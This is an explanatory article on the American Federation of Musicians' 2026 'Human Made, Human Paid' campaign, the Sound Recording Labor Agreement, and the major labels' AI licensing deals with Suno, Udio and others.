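# The American Federation of Musicians' "Human Made, Human Paid" campaign and the dispute over AI licensing of recorded music

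## The campaign and the contract it seeks to change

"Human Made, Human Paid" is a public campaign by the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union of instrumental musicians in the United States and Canada. It concerns generative AI, software that learns from a large amount of existing work and then produces new work, in this case music. The union wants record companies to get musicians' consent, credit them and pay them when recordings they play on are used to train such software.

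The AFM launched the campaign on 20 October 2026, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026). That was two weeks before the union was due to resume talks with the major record companies over a new Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), the contract that sets pay and conditions for musicians who play on records. Two of those companies, Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group, had already signed licensing deals with the AI music services Suno and Udio, and the union had sued over those deals.

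### What the union launched

The campaign exists mostly on a website, the American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* (2026), which has a petition, a page of frequently asked questions and a notice that graphics for sharing online will follow. The petition form, the AFM's *Music technology changes. Fair compensation must keep up*, gives signers a prewritten message to pass on. It does not show how many people have signed, so outsiders cannot use it to gauge the campaign's support. The petition has no legal force, but it serves to put public pressure on the companies that negotiate with the union. The AFM wants "strict, binding guardrails" in its next contract with them.

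Bruce Houghton (2026) lists the campaign's three demands in *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign*, an article for the trade site Hypebot. Consent means that musicians may approve or refuse the use of their recorded performances to train a generative model or to build a synthetic copy of their voice or playing. Credit means full and open attribution whenever recordings that include union performers are used to train a model or as input to one. Compensation means a direct share of the revenue, licence fees and later royalties that a label earns from deals with AI developers.

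On its home page, the campaign asks for consent without specifying whether musicians would have to opt in or opt out. Mikael Elsila (2026), in *Musicians Take On A.I*, an article for the magazine of the AFM's New York branch, explains consent as the ability "to opt in or out", which covers both rules. Under an opt-in rule, a label may use a performance only after the musician agrees; under an opt-out rule, it may go ahead unless the musician objects. For a catalogue that goes back decades, with many players who have retired or died, the choice between them would decide what happens to a large part of the recordings.

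"We are not here to fight technology or tools for music creation," the American Federation of Musicians writes on the site. Will Wells, a composer, producer and AFM member whom Houghton quotes, says members support human creators and want them paid for their labour, and do not want to stop technical progress. The union's president, Tino Gagliardi, criticised the companies more bluntly in a statement to Rolling Stone, which the Labor Heritage Foundation reprints: "The record labels cannot pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry."

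### The players, the owners and the models

The AFM dates from 1896 and is based in New York. Its members play in orchestras, bands, clubs and theatres, and for film, television, advertisements and records. The union puts its membership at 70,000 on the campaign site, and Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* (2026) reports the same figure from the union's court complaint. Houghton and the Labor Heritage Foundation both put it above 80,000 but give no source, so the union's figure is safer. Both figures count all members, only some of whom make records.

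Most commercial recordings involve two kinds of performer. The featured artist, whose name is on the cover, usually has an individual contract with the label that pays royalties, a percentage of what the record earns. The label hires session musicians, such as the string section behind a pop singer or a guitarist who comes in for an afternoon, to play on the recording. They usually work for a union rate per session.

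A record also carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody and words. The other covers the sound recording, meaning the particular recorded performance, and the label usually owns it. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on an artists' rights blog, describes the SRLA as a work-for-hire agreement. Under US copyright law, this makes the employer the author from the start, so the player never holds the copyright. The post also argues that performers keep other rights, such as rights in their identity, that the label cannot license away. But a session musician cannot use the recording copyright to block a licence, and she normally has no royalty contract that entitles her to part of the fee. She does have the union contract, which is why the AFM has raised the AI issue there.

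The licences at issue let AI companies train on recordings. An AI music generator such as Suno or Udio produces new audio from a user's written description or from a sample of sound. To make this possible, its developer trains a model on a very large number of recordings, using a computer to adjust the model's internal numbers a little at a time until the model can produce audio with similar patterns. Elsila uses a guitar riff as an example. The software takes in the whole song containing the riff and cuts it into small units of data called tokens, or turns it into spectrograms, charts of the frequencies present at each moment. It then converts these into long rows of numbers and looks for regularities in them. Afterwards the model can generate a part that resembles the riff in style without repeating it.

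Elsila notes that a generator that simply played the riff back would already be breaking copyright law and would be easy to track. Players have a much harder time objecting to a part that only imitates the riff's style. The union therefore focuses on the corpus, the collection of recordings fed into the generator. Elsila reasons that AI cannot exploit a musician's work if that work is not in the corpus.

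A developer with millions of recordings to train on would hardly notice the absence of one guitarist, so refusing individually protects that guitarist's work but gives them little bargaining power. Elsila therefore says musicians' leverage comes from acting collectively through the union. He also calls unpaid training "theft", as AFM officials often do, though the union's lawsuit is for breach of contract, a narrower claim.

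### What the Sound Recording Labor Agreement covers

The SRLA is a collective agreement, in which a union negotiates minimum terms for everyone who does a certain kind of work. Employers may offer better terms but not worse ones. The AFM is bargaining over it with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. According to the union's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet* (2026), other labels can join the agreement by signing a letter of acceptance, either for all their recordings or for a single project. Any AI terms the four large companies concede could therefore also apply to many smaller labels.

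The American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet* (2026), the main guide for musicians, defines "musician" broadly to include instrumentalists, session leaders, the contractors who assemble the players, and the arrangers, orchestrators and copyists who prepare the written parts. The definition also includes anyone who makes a computer, sequencer or synthesizer produce music. The agreement applies to sessions in the United States and Canada for "phonograph records", a term that now covers vinyl, CDs, downloads, streaming and any similar future format. It does not cover composers, and music recorded for films comes under a different AFM contract.

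The union states on its campaign site that the contract "covers all major label recordings" in the two countries. That is a little too broad, since the contract covers only the instrumental and music-preparation work on those recordings. SAG-AFTRA's *Does Sound Recordings Department cover instrumental musicians* confirms that vocalists come under SAG-AFTRA, the union best known for representing screen actors, and instrumentalists under the AFM. Press accounts sometimes blur this distinction. Houghton, for example, describes the campaign as a defence of "instrumentalists and vocalists". Even if the AFM won everything it asks for in a new SRLA, another union's contract would still set the terms for most singers.

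The agreement partly covers featured artists who play instruments. It classes a musician or band as a "royalty artist" if their record deal pays at least 3 per cent of the suggested retail price. These artists receive one basic session fee for each song, sometimes as part of the advance on signing, plus pension and health contributions.

The American Federation of Musicians tells players not to sign waivers, because the SRLA forbids employers to require them or to pressure musicians into signing them. Asking each session player to sign a consent form for AI use would seem to conflict with that rule, so a label has a strong reason to settle AI rights with the union.

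### How a session player is paid

The basic unit is a three-hour session, which may yield no more than 15 minutes of recorded music. The rates below have applied since 3 February 2025.

| Work or contribution | Current rate |
|---|---|
| Basic three-hour session | $488.29 |
| The same session for a leader, a contractor or a musician playing alone | $976.58 |
| "Special" session of an hour and a half, two tracks at most | $322.29 |
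| Each half-hour of overtime in a basic session | $162.76 |
| Extra for playing a second instrument in a basic session | $97.66 |
| Three-hour session on an approved low-budget project | $274.32 |
| Employer's pension contribution in the US | 14.09% of union-scale wages |
| Employer's health contribution | $30 for the first service of the day, $25 for each further one |

A violinist in a string section thus earns $488.29 for a morning's work, and the label adds $68.80 for her pension and $30 for health, for a total of $587.09. If a guitarist records a second part over the first, the label pays as though it had hired two guitarists. These are minimums, and a player in demand can ask for more.

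Later income mostly reaches musicians indirectly. The American Federation of Musicians tells employers that they owe no further money directly to the musicians on a track for sales and streams, and that they instead pay a small percentage of that revenue into several funds. Payments on physical and digital sales go to the Sound Recording Special Payments Fund, which distributes them to musicians. A further payment on physical sales supports the Music Performance Trust Fund. Labels other than the majors pay their share for on-demand streaming into the pension fund, without assigning it to particular players. A separate body, SoundExchange, collects payments for online radio and other streaming where the listener does not choose the track.

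The contract sets separate terms for some kinds of reuse. A label may put an unaltered track on a "best of" album without paying extra. When it licenses a recording for sampling, it pays the Special Payments Fund $400 for the first sample and $250 for each additional one, with different terms once the new song has brought in more than $25,000. If an artist tours with a recorded backing track, a musician who played on the track but is not on stage receives either $170 a show or a lump sum of $5,000 for six months or $9,000 for twelve, plus pension contributions.

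This price list does not include AI training. Complete Music Update's *AFM insists 'new use' clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026) notes that no standard agreement for AI training exists yet. The question in the union's lawsuit is whether a general clause on "new use" covers it.

All of this depends on a report known as a B-4 form, which the leader and the employer sign after each session. It lists the track titles, the players, their instruments and what each is owed, so it serves as both an invoice and a record of who played on what. Musicians who file late can lose their claim, because the label's obligation lapses if it has no form within 18 months of the session or six months of the record's release, whichever comes first. In *Organizing for the Future*, Sarah Haines (2026), the New York branch's vice president for recording, urges members to file because credit and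 payment for AI use both require knowing who played on a recording. The existing records evidently need improvement. In the *SLRA Negotiations Report* from AFM Local 47, the Los Angeles branch, Caleb Vaughn, a rank-and-file representative at the talks, puts modern payment and record-keeping systems first among the aims for the new contract, ahead of clear language on AI.

### From the January talks to the October launch

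The parties have rewritten the SRLA for a new technology before. The American Federation of Musicians' *New Recording Agreement* (2017) announced a tentative three-year contract with the same four companies, with raises of 3 per cent a year. The union's negotiators had fought to tie residuals (payments after the session) and pension funding to streaming as listeners moved away from CDs and downloads.

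The current agreement took effect on 13 March 2023 and expired on 31 January 2026. The Toronto Musicians' Association's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* page lists an extension of the rates to 31 July, and the American Federation of Musicians tells players that those rates stay in force until the two sides negotiate and ratify an increase. Musicians could therefore keep recording under the old terms during the talks.

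The first round took place in Los Angeles on 13–15 January 2026, and a second began in New York on 10 March. *AFM Rally for AI Protections & Fair Pay* (2026), the American Federation of Musicians' questions and answers for members, lists two priorities. One is consent, compensation and credit for the use of musicians' work in machine learning and generative AI. The other is higher wages and wider access to health care and retirement benefits.

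On 11 March the union rallied in Times Square for both priorities. It had invited members of SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild and other entertainment unions, hoping to keep the labels from using "divide and conquer" tactics, as David Salazar (2026) reported in *AFM Stages Demonstration at Times Square As Sound Recording Negotiations Continue*. According to Elsila, those who came included Congressman Jerry Nadler and leaders of the actors' and writers' unions, and the day's slogan was "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" In *Stop A.I. Theft*, a petition to the record labels that accompanied the rally, the AFM's director of communications, Antoinette Follett, called the two priorities "non-negotiable".

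On 5 June, the AFM sued Universal and Warner in federal court in New York over the Suno and Udio licences. In Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music* (2026), a Universal spokesperson said the company would keep working to resolve any issues through the negotiations, while Warner called the suit "unproductive" and looked forward to resuming talks as scheduled. The union filed an amended complaint on 24 July. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* (2026) described the contract talks as still in progress and centred on AI. Haines came back from the AFM's summer convention in Ottawa with the impression that AI was on everyone's mind, both as a threat and as a reason to organise.

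The public message changed between March and October. The March petition asked for both AI protections and economic security, and it presented the AI terms as a way to prevent generative AI from displacing musicians. The October campaign leaves wages and health care to the negotiators and seeks public support only on AI. Its language is milder, accepting the technology and seeking terms for its use. This aim is easier to write into a contract than preventing displacement, but it is also more modest, because a label could get every player's consent, credit them all and pay them, and the resulting model might still take some of their work.

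Houghton compares the campaign to the tactics of the Writers Guild and SAG-AFTRA, which turned their contract talks with the film and television studios into a public argument about AI. The AFM launched its campaign 14 days before its talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Hollywood Records were due to resume on 3 November.

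## The record companies' AI deals and their case

On 24 June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued the start-ups Suno and Udio for copying recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and then Suno the following month. Universal has licensed only Udio, though some accounts of the AFM's dispute imply that both companies licensed both services. Universal was still suing Suno in September 2026, when it and Sony filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings, according to The News International's *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (2026). Sony had not settled with either service by then.

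### What the labels alleged in 2024

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' US trade body, managed the two cases against Suno in Boston and Udio in New York. In UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024), which opened the Suno case, the companies alleged that Suno had copied decades of popular recordings to train its model. They had tested the service with prompts that described particular records. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), from the union's own lawsuit, describes one of these tests, in which a request for 1950s rock and roll with an "energetic male vocalist" produced 29 outputs that the labels said evoked Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". Suno called its training data confidential and claimed fair use, the defence in US law that allows some copying without permission. It has since admitted taking audio from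 YouTube for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

The labels said this copying hurt artists as well as themselves. They wrote that Suno already had more than 10 million users and that its output could saturate the market and "ultimately drown out" the recordings Suno was trained on. They also objected that Suno neither credited nor compensated the artists. AI tracks, they added, "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists", a passage the AFM now quotes against them. Streaming services generally divide a share of their revenue according to plays, so each play of an AI track leaves slightly less for everyone else.

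The labels wrote that AI music tools could help musicians if developers had "the permission and participation of copyright owners", and they did not ask the courts to stop AI music altogether. They pointed to their earlier licences for streaming, gaming and fitness services. The labels are usually the copyright owners, so their condition did not require anyone to ask the musicians.

The RIAA used broader language in public. In its press release *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024), chief executive Mitch Glazier attacked services that copy "an artist's life's work" without "consent or pay". The AFM's president, Tino Gagliardi, backed the lawsuits in the same release and asked for consent, credit and fair compensation for musicians. The union has since made the same three demands of the labels.

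### Two settlements with Udio and one with Suno

Universal and Udio announced their deal on 29 October 2025. Universal Music Group (2025) said in the joint statement that Udio would launch a subscription service in 2026, using a new model trained on authorised and licensed music. Until then, Udio would keep its existing product inside a "walled garden", where users can make and play songs but cannot take them elsewhere. It would also add filters and fingerprinting, which recognises a recording from its sound. Udio told its users in *A New Era of Music* that artists would set permissions for what people could make with their voice and style.

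Udio stopped downloads immediately, and Newsday reported a backlash and an apparent exodus of paying users. Udio then gave people 48 hours to retrieve their songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported that users cannot upload their songs to streaming services under the Universal deal. The AFM alleged as late as July 2026 that Udio lets users market their tracks on services like Spotify, but it relied on a court filing from before the settlement.

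Warner settled with Udio on similar terms on 19 November. The licence covers both recordings and songs, according to Music Week's *Warner Music Group signs AI licensing agreement with Udio*, and Udio was again to use models trained on licensed music.

Warner's deal with Suno, announced on 25 November, left users more freedom. Warner Music Group (2025) said Suno would replace its models with licensed ones in 2026. Free users would no longer be able to download songs, while paying users would get a monthly download quota and could buy more. Suno also bought Songkick, Warner's concert-listing service.

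The announcement promised artists and songwriters "full control" over whether and how new AI songs use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions, a list that omits recorded performances. A singer can therefore keep her voice out of other people's AI songs, but the bassist on her record gains nothing from the promise, because users are unlikely to ask for him by name and his part may still be used as training data.

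Other reporting suggests that the labels intended this gap. The trade publication Complete Music Update reported in *US musicians’ union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026) that the majors seemed to be planning to include their whole catalogues in AI training without consulting artists, but to seek an artist's approval for voice clones and a songwriter's for remixes and mash-ups. Jason Boyarski, a music lawyer quoted in AXS TV's *31 Music Groups Warn Labels and Publishers to Stop Misusing Artist Rights*, said some labels had already decided that they "technically don't need special approvals to train".

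### The licences that followed

Sony has kept suing Suno and Udio, but it licenses music to other AI companies. On 20 November 2025 all three majors and their publishing arms announced separate deals with Klay Vision, a Los Angeles start-up, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform* reported. Klay planned a streaming service on which users could remake songs in other styles, and the deals let it train on millions of recordings, according to *Major Labels Announce Deal with AI Music Startup* (Moderelli, 2025). The AFM's lawsuit concerns only Suno and Udio, so it leaves Sony out. But Sony is negotiating the new SRLA, and an AI clause in that agreement could also apply to its Klay deal.

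Udio's new service is the licensed product with the best-documented design. Cherie Hu, who runs the research firm Water & Music, obtained a recording of a private demonstration that Udio gave in April 2026 with the music publisher Kobalt. Hu, in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*, described a phone app with four modes:

- **Cover** produces an existing song in another artist's style, with the original words and music.
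- **Reimagine** keeps the words and replaces the music.
- **Remix** moves an existing recording into another genre.
- **Create** sets a user's own words to a chosen artist's voice, within limits on topic, language and style.

Users must choose an artist and a song, and only artists and songwriters who have opted in are available. Each time a user presses "create", the app generates royalties for the artist, the songwriter and the other rights holders. The artist's rights holder, often the label, owns the resulting recording, and the user cannot export it. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said at the demonstration that the company could not trace how other recordings in the training data had shaped a result. Royalties therefore depend on the artist and song the user picks. A session player on one of the millions of other recordings used to train the model would have no claim on a particular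 creation. Udio planned to release the app later in 2026.

Universal has since licensed more services of this closed or remix-based kind. On 21 May 2026 it agreed to let Spotify sell subscribers an add-on for making AI covers and remixes of Universal's songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio's licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. Spotify was still building a remix tool on 3 December, according to *Der KI-Round-up* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), a review of the year's deals in the German trade magazine MusikWoche.

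In August Universal granted a licence to Hook, an app that lets users remix short clips but does not generate new songs. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Partners with AI-Powered Remix App Hook* (2026) reported that artists and rights holders can set permissions for each song and feature. On 10 September Universal Music Group (2026) announced a licence for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice and audio models, to build a platform for remixes, mash-ups and "personalized vocal experiences" with participating artists. ElevenLabs will keep the platform separate from its existing app, which generates original songs.

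Suno released v6, its first set of licensed models, on 9 September and retired its earlier models the same day. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch". The data came partly from its partners, Warner and the music companies BMG and Believe, and included nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno also used records of which version of a song its customers preferred, since the service makes two of each.

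If Brody is right, v6 addresses part of the AFM's July complaint, in which the union objected that the deals appeared to let Suno keep building on models trained without permission. Universal and Sony dispute his account, arguing in their September lawsuit that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

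Universal and Warner have taken different positions on the harm they jointly described in 2024. If AI tracks dilute the royalty pool, the obvious safeguard is to keep them off streaming services. Universal insists on this, and its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, has singled out Suno's reluctance to build a walled garden as an issue in the litigation between the two companies. Warner accepted paid downloads with a monthly cap, which slows but does not stop the spread of AI tracks to other services.

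Universal's closed approach protects musicians' existing income better, but it may bring in much less new money for them to share. Hu found that the most popular tracks on the closed version of Udio drew about 100 plays a month, while Suno's regularly passed 200,000. In February 2026, Suno had 2 million paying subscribers and annual revenue running at about $300 million.

### What the companies have said about the money

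The companies have announced what their AI partners may build in some detail, but have said little about what those partners pay.

| Deal | Payment for past copying | Income for artists |
|---|---|---|
| Universal–Udio, October 2025 | "Compensatory legal settlement", sum undisclosed | "Further revenue opportunities" for artists and songwriters |
| Warner–Udio, November 2025 | Lawsuit settled, sum undisclosed | New revenue streams for artists and songwriters |
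| Warner–Suno, November 2025 | Lawsuit settled, sum undisclosed | New revenue streams for artists and songwriters |
| All three majors–Klay, November 2025 | No settlement announced | No shares disclosed |
| Universal–ElevenLabs, September 2026 | No settlement announced | Artists and songwriters to "share in the value created" |

Brody said that Suno's agreements share revenue with rightsholders but would not give the terms, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). His statement does not show how much of that money the labels pass on to performers.

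The AFM does not know the terms either. It alleges the main ones "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. The alleged terms include payment for past infringement, a licence covering both earlier and future training, and continuing revenue for the labels. The union also alleges that Universal and Warner have refused to tell it which recordings they licensed.

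Universal has made the most promises about sharing the proceeds with artists. Its chairman, Lucian Grainge, said the Udio deal showed a commitment to "do what's right by our artists and songwriters". Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reported that Universal's artists would receive compensation from both the settlement and the new licences. The joint announcement is vaguer, promising artists "further revenue opportunities" from the licences without committing Universal to pass on any of the settlement. Briefly's *Universal Music Group and AI Music Company Udio Reach Agreement in Lawsuit*, an aggregator's summary and a weaker source, adds that participating artists will receive money for both training and outputs. None of these accounts gives a percentage.

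Even a promise to share the settlement might not bring artists any cash. The day after the Udio announcement, the Music Artists Coalition, which represents performers and songwriters, asked whether Universal would pay the money to artists or set it against their "unrecouped balances". These are advances that a label has paid an artist and not yet earned back from the artist's royalties. If Universal set the money against them, an artist might see only a smaller debt on a royalty statement.

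Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, called the Suno deal "a victory for the creative community that benefits everyone". The company said the partnership would compensate artists, songwriters and "the wider creative community". That phrase could include session musicians, but Warner specified no payment for them. Sony has promised even less. In the joint Klay announcement, the three majors spoke of "fully respecting the rights of artists, songwriters, and rightsholders" and released few other details, as North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (2025) noted. AXS TV describes a contract from B1 Recordings, a dance label that Sony owns, which claimed "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use a recording in generative AI, including for training.

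Two public hints about how the money is divided come from music publishing. Bob Bruderman, Kobalt's chief digital officer, said at the Starstruck demonstration that songwriters would earn "significantly more" than they do from ordinary streaming. Hu adds that Kobalt's own deal with ElevenLabs pays equally for songs and recordings. If songwriters gain a larger share of the same income, a smaller share will be left for the recordings that session musicians play on.

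In an open letter in June 2026, 31 artists' organisations objected that labels were opting artists in to these arrangements by default. A spokesperson for the IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, replied that music companies were "leading the fight" for artists' and songwriters' rights. The spokesperson said that IFPI members had taken different approaches, but that they had sued infringers, pushed for legislation and developed licences "that return revenue to artists and songwriters". As quoted by AXS TV, the spokesperson defended the companies' conduct towards technology firms but did not address the complaint about default consent or mention session musicians.

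### The companies' argument

The labels' case begins with their ownership of the recordings. In their 2024 complaint, they said they had built their catalogues by "discovering, developing, and promoting human recording artists" and had invested substantially in little-known performers as well as stars. The AFM does not contest their ownership, and states in its own complaint that Universal, Warner Records and Atlantic, a Warner label, own or exclusively control the copyrights in recordings its members played on.

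A label loses its investment if a record fails, while the session musician receives the agreed rate either way. The argument about pay is that the musician sold a performance at a known price, and the company that took the financial risk is entitled to the later income. This argument is strong for ordinary sales but weaker for new kinds of use, because the session fee has never covered every later use. The labels have already agreed in the SRLA to pay extra when someone samples a recording or an artist tours with it as a backing track.

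The companies can also argue that licensing is better for musicians than the practical alternative. Suno and Udio copied recordings first and claimed fair use afterwards. If the courts accept that defence, labels and musicians could get no payment for training and have no control over the results. By suing and then settling, Universal got Udio to close its service, and Warner got Suno to limit downloads and replace its models. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit for ethical generative AI, called the Udio deal "a huge win for Universal, and for the music industry as a whole".

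He said this on the understanding that Udio would seek artists' and songwriters' permission, which the later reporting on training puts in doubt. A licence by itself also doesn't remove the danger the labels described in 2024, that AI tracks would compete with human recordings, because a track competes just as well whether or not its maker paid for the training data. The limits on distribution address that danger much better than the licence fees do.

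The labels can point out that featured artists choose whether to take part and are paid if they do. Artists who join Starstruck earn a royalty each time someone uses their work, and the app doesn't include the voices or songs of artists who stay out. Universal's spokesperson said in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit* that the company makes "responsible AI licensing agreements" to ensure that artists and songwriters are compensated. The choice and the royalties help session musicians least, because the products are built around names that fans recognise.

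The companies say that collective bargaining should determine what musicians receive from the AI deals. Universal argues that it owes nothing under the present contract because no AFM agreement sets a rate for AI use, but it has not told the court that musicians should get nothing. At a hearing on 21 July 2026, Judge Edgardo Ramos summarised its position as a duty to "sit down with AFM or the artists" and work out how far they will benefit. Universal's lead counsel, Orin Snyder, replied, "Exactly." Warner takes a similar position and, according to Music Business Worldwide, accused the union of suing to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". Warner's lawyer said the two sides had already exchanged proposals on AI pay.

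This argument has some merit, because a negotiated rate could cover every signatory label and spare a judge from inventing a price. Earlier payments for sampling came about in much the same way. The timing weakens the argument, though, because Universal and Warner signed with Udio and Suno in October and November 2025, before the SRLA talks opened in January 2026. A new contract will pay musicians for those first licences only if the companies agree to make its AI terms retroactive. The union must also bargain for a share of income without knowing how large that income is, and it says the companies will not give it a list of the recordings the income comes from.

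## The union's case for consent, credit and compensation

The labels claim the income from AI licences because they own the recordings. The AFM answers that musicians made those recordings worth licensing. In a statement reprinted by the Labor Heritage Foundation, AFM president Tino Gagliardi objected to deals that bypass the artists "who made those music catalogs valuable in the first place".

### Why the union says players are owed a share

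Local 802 AFM, the union's New York branch, argues that when AI training on a recording earns money, the backing players should get some of it. It cites Marcus Miller's opening bass line on Bill Withers' "Just the Two of Us" and James Jamerson's bass part on Marvin Gaye's "What's Going On". Neither bassist was the named artist, but it is hard to imagine either record without him. A model trained on the finished recording learns from the bass as well as from the singer and the song. The branch complained that the bills then pending would pay only featured artists and rights owners.

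Those players may also have to compete with the model's output, since Local 802 expects "facsimile" recordings to cost less than real sessions. In its July complaint, the American Federation of Musicians cites the streaming service Deezer, which in April 2026 was receiving almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 44 per cent of its uploads. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported nearly 90,000 such tracks a day but said they drew only 1–3 per cent of streams.

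The AFM also points to its history with earlier technologies. The union says its contracts have had new-use clauses in some form since as early as the 1940s, and recorded music has since moved from vinyl, cassettes and CDs to file sharing and then streaming. AI more closely resembles the situation in 1942, when records threatened to replace live players and radio orchestras altogether, than the move from vinyl to CDs, when people still bought the same performances. According to another article from Local 802 AFM, the union struck against the labels in 1942 and eventually won the Music Performance Trust Fund.

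That fund pays for free live concerts, so its money goes to working musicians whether or not they played on the records. It is a precedent for helping musicians who lose work to a technology, but the AFM now wants payment for musicians whose recordings AI uses. The union won the fund by striking and bargaining, which lends some support to the labels' view that negotiation should settle AI pay.

The union relies heavily on the warnings in the labels' 2024 lawsuits to argue that AI harms musicians. In a brief filed on 4 September, it called the companies' position "especially untenable given what they told the courts in June 2024", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*. According to Houghton, the union's point is that the majors cannot consistently insist that technology companies pay for training data and then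 give nothing to the people who played on it.

This is a good argument about fairness, but the labels have not strictly contradicted themselves, because they sued as copyright owners and session players do not own the copyrights. The labels' warnings were also allegations that no court has tested. National Law Review's *Universal Music Group May Have Admitted "Dilution" Theory in Copyright Infringement Case* (2026) argues that later remarks by Universal's Michael Nash undercut the claim that a flood of AI music lowers the value of existing work.

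Judge Ramos seemed to see merit in the fairness argument. At the July hearing he noted that the labels were presumably benefiting from the licences and asked why they shouldn't pay the music's "authors". His question assumed that the musicians who played the music were its authors, but legally the author is their employer.

### What each demand would give a session player

**Consent** would be the largest change, because a label can currently license a recording for training without asking the people who played on it. According to Houghton, the union wants musicians to have a right to refuse, but Gagliardi has also used softer language, asking in a statement quoted by Elsila for "a decisive say in how their work is used, sampled, or imitated". A union committee that approves licences for all members might count as a decisive say, but it would not let an individual musician refuse.

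The AFM has not said publicly whether it wants to consent on behalf of all its members or let each player decide. If the union consents for everyone, a member's playing could be used to train AI with her union's approval even if she objects to AI altogether, but the union cannot promise the labels a complete catalogue in return for a good price if each player decides. If rights in a performer's identity stay with the performer, as The Trichordist argues, it is also not clear that a union could sign them away any more than a label could.

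The union also states no starting date for its demand. On its campaign site, it asks for consent "whenever our work is used", which would naturally include the old recordings that make up most of what a label has to license. But Jamerson died in 1983, and the union does not explain who would decide for him. Refusal can also come too late, because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to train a new model without that recording.

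The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) has not said whether control over training or control over output matters more. On its campaign site, the union claims both under the phrase "AI development and music generation". Existing deals treat them separately. Audrey Benoualid, a music lawyer quoted by AXS TV, said the industry was starting to treat "training, or inputs, and outputs" differently. If the union won only a ban on unauthorised imitation, it would help a guitarist with a famous sound far more than a violinist in a string section.

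The union's lawsuit seeks damages and declarations that the labels owed musicians payment and information, but not an order stopping the licences. The contract clause the union relies on requires payment and notice, but not the musicians' permission. A right to refuse would therefore have to come from the new Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA) or from legislation.

For a session player, the more useful kind of **credit** is notice to the union. The current SRLA includes a form on which a label reports a new use, giving the recording, its date, the artists on it, the intended use and the company receiving it. The AFM says it has not received this information about the Suno and Udio deals, and without it a retired drummer, for example, has no practical way of learning that a label has licensed his work. The union could use the information to look up each session's B-4 form, find out who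 played and claim payment for them.

The public attribution that Houghton describes would go further. An album credit helps a musician who gets work through reputation because listeners and producers can connect the name with a particular sound. A public list of everyone on millions of recordings would help less with that, but it would let players check whether their own work was included, so the union could reasonably want both.

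**Compensation** would come from the settlement money that Universal and Warner received for past copying and from their continuing licence income. The AFM alleges that they have shared neither with its members. Having both sources could matter to a musician who played on a recording that Suno copied before the settlement but Warner later left out of the licence. She would have no claim on the licence income, so only a share of the settlement would pay her.

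The union has a harder case for the settlement money. The labels recovered it as copyright owners, for unauthorised copying that they had sued to stop. Warner also denies that players have a right to any AI licensing revenue. It argued in a letter to the court that AFM members have suffered no injury because no contract entitles them to a portion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit*. The union has published no percentage or formula for sharing either the settlement money or the licensing revenue.

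### One riff and the whole catalogue

The AFM needs some way to make the labels agree. Elsila argues that losing one guitar riff would barely affect a generator, so musicians have power only if they withhold their work together. Anthropic, an AI company, made the first half of this argument in court when defending itself against music publishers. It said that any individual piece of training data has only a marginal effect on a large language model and that what matters is a large and diverse set, according to MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying so and was discussing a model that produces text, but the same reasoning probably holds for music.

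This premise complicates the union's case for compensation. If one recording adds almost nothing to a model, a developer can argue that it is worth almost nothing, and each player's share would be even smaller. The union can avoid this problem by asking for one payment for the whole catalogue and dividing it among the players, but the money would then look less like a royalty for an individual musician's playing.

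The second half of Elsila's argument, that musicians can withhold their work together, is weaker. He writes that the four companies own "tens of thousands of hours" of music by AFM members. At three and a half minutes a track, 50,000 hours would be about 860,000 recordings. The labels say Suno used "millions" of theirs, so even all the AFM's recorded work might be a minority of a generator's training data. Suno says it trained its v6 models without anything from Universal or Sony. If that is true, a developer can build a commercial generator without two of the three largest catalogues, and presumably without AFM members' work too.

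The musicians also do not hold the files, so a label can hand over its whole catalogue without any player's cooperation, and a player who objects cannot take a recording back. Elsila says labels "must not be able to" include musicians' work without consent, credit and pay, but the union has not yet won that rule and so cannot use it to put pressure on the labels.

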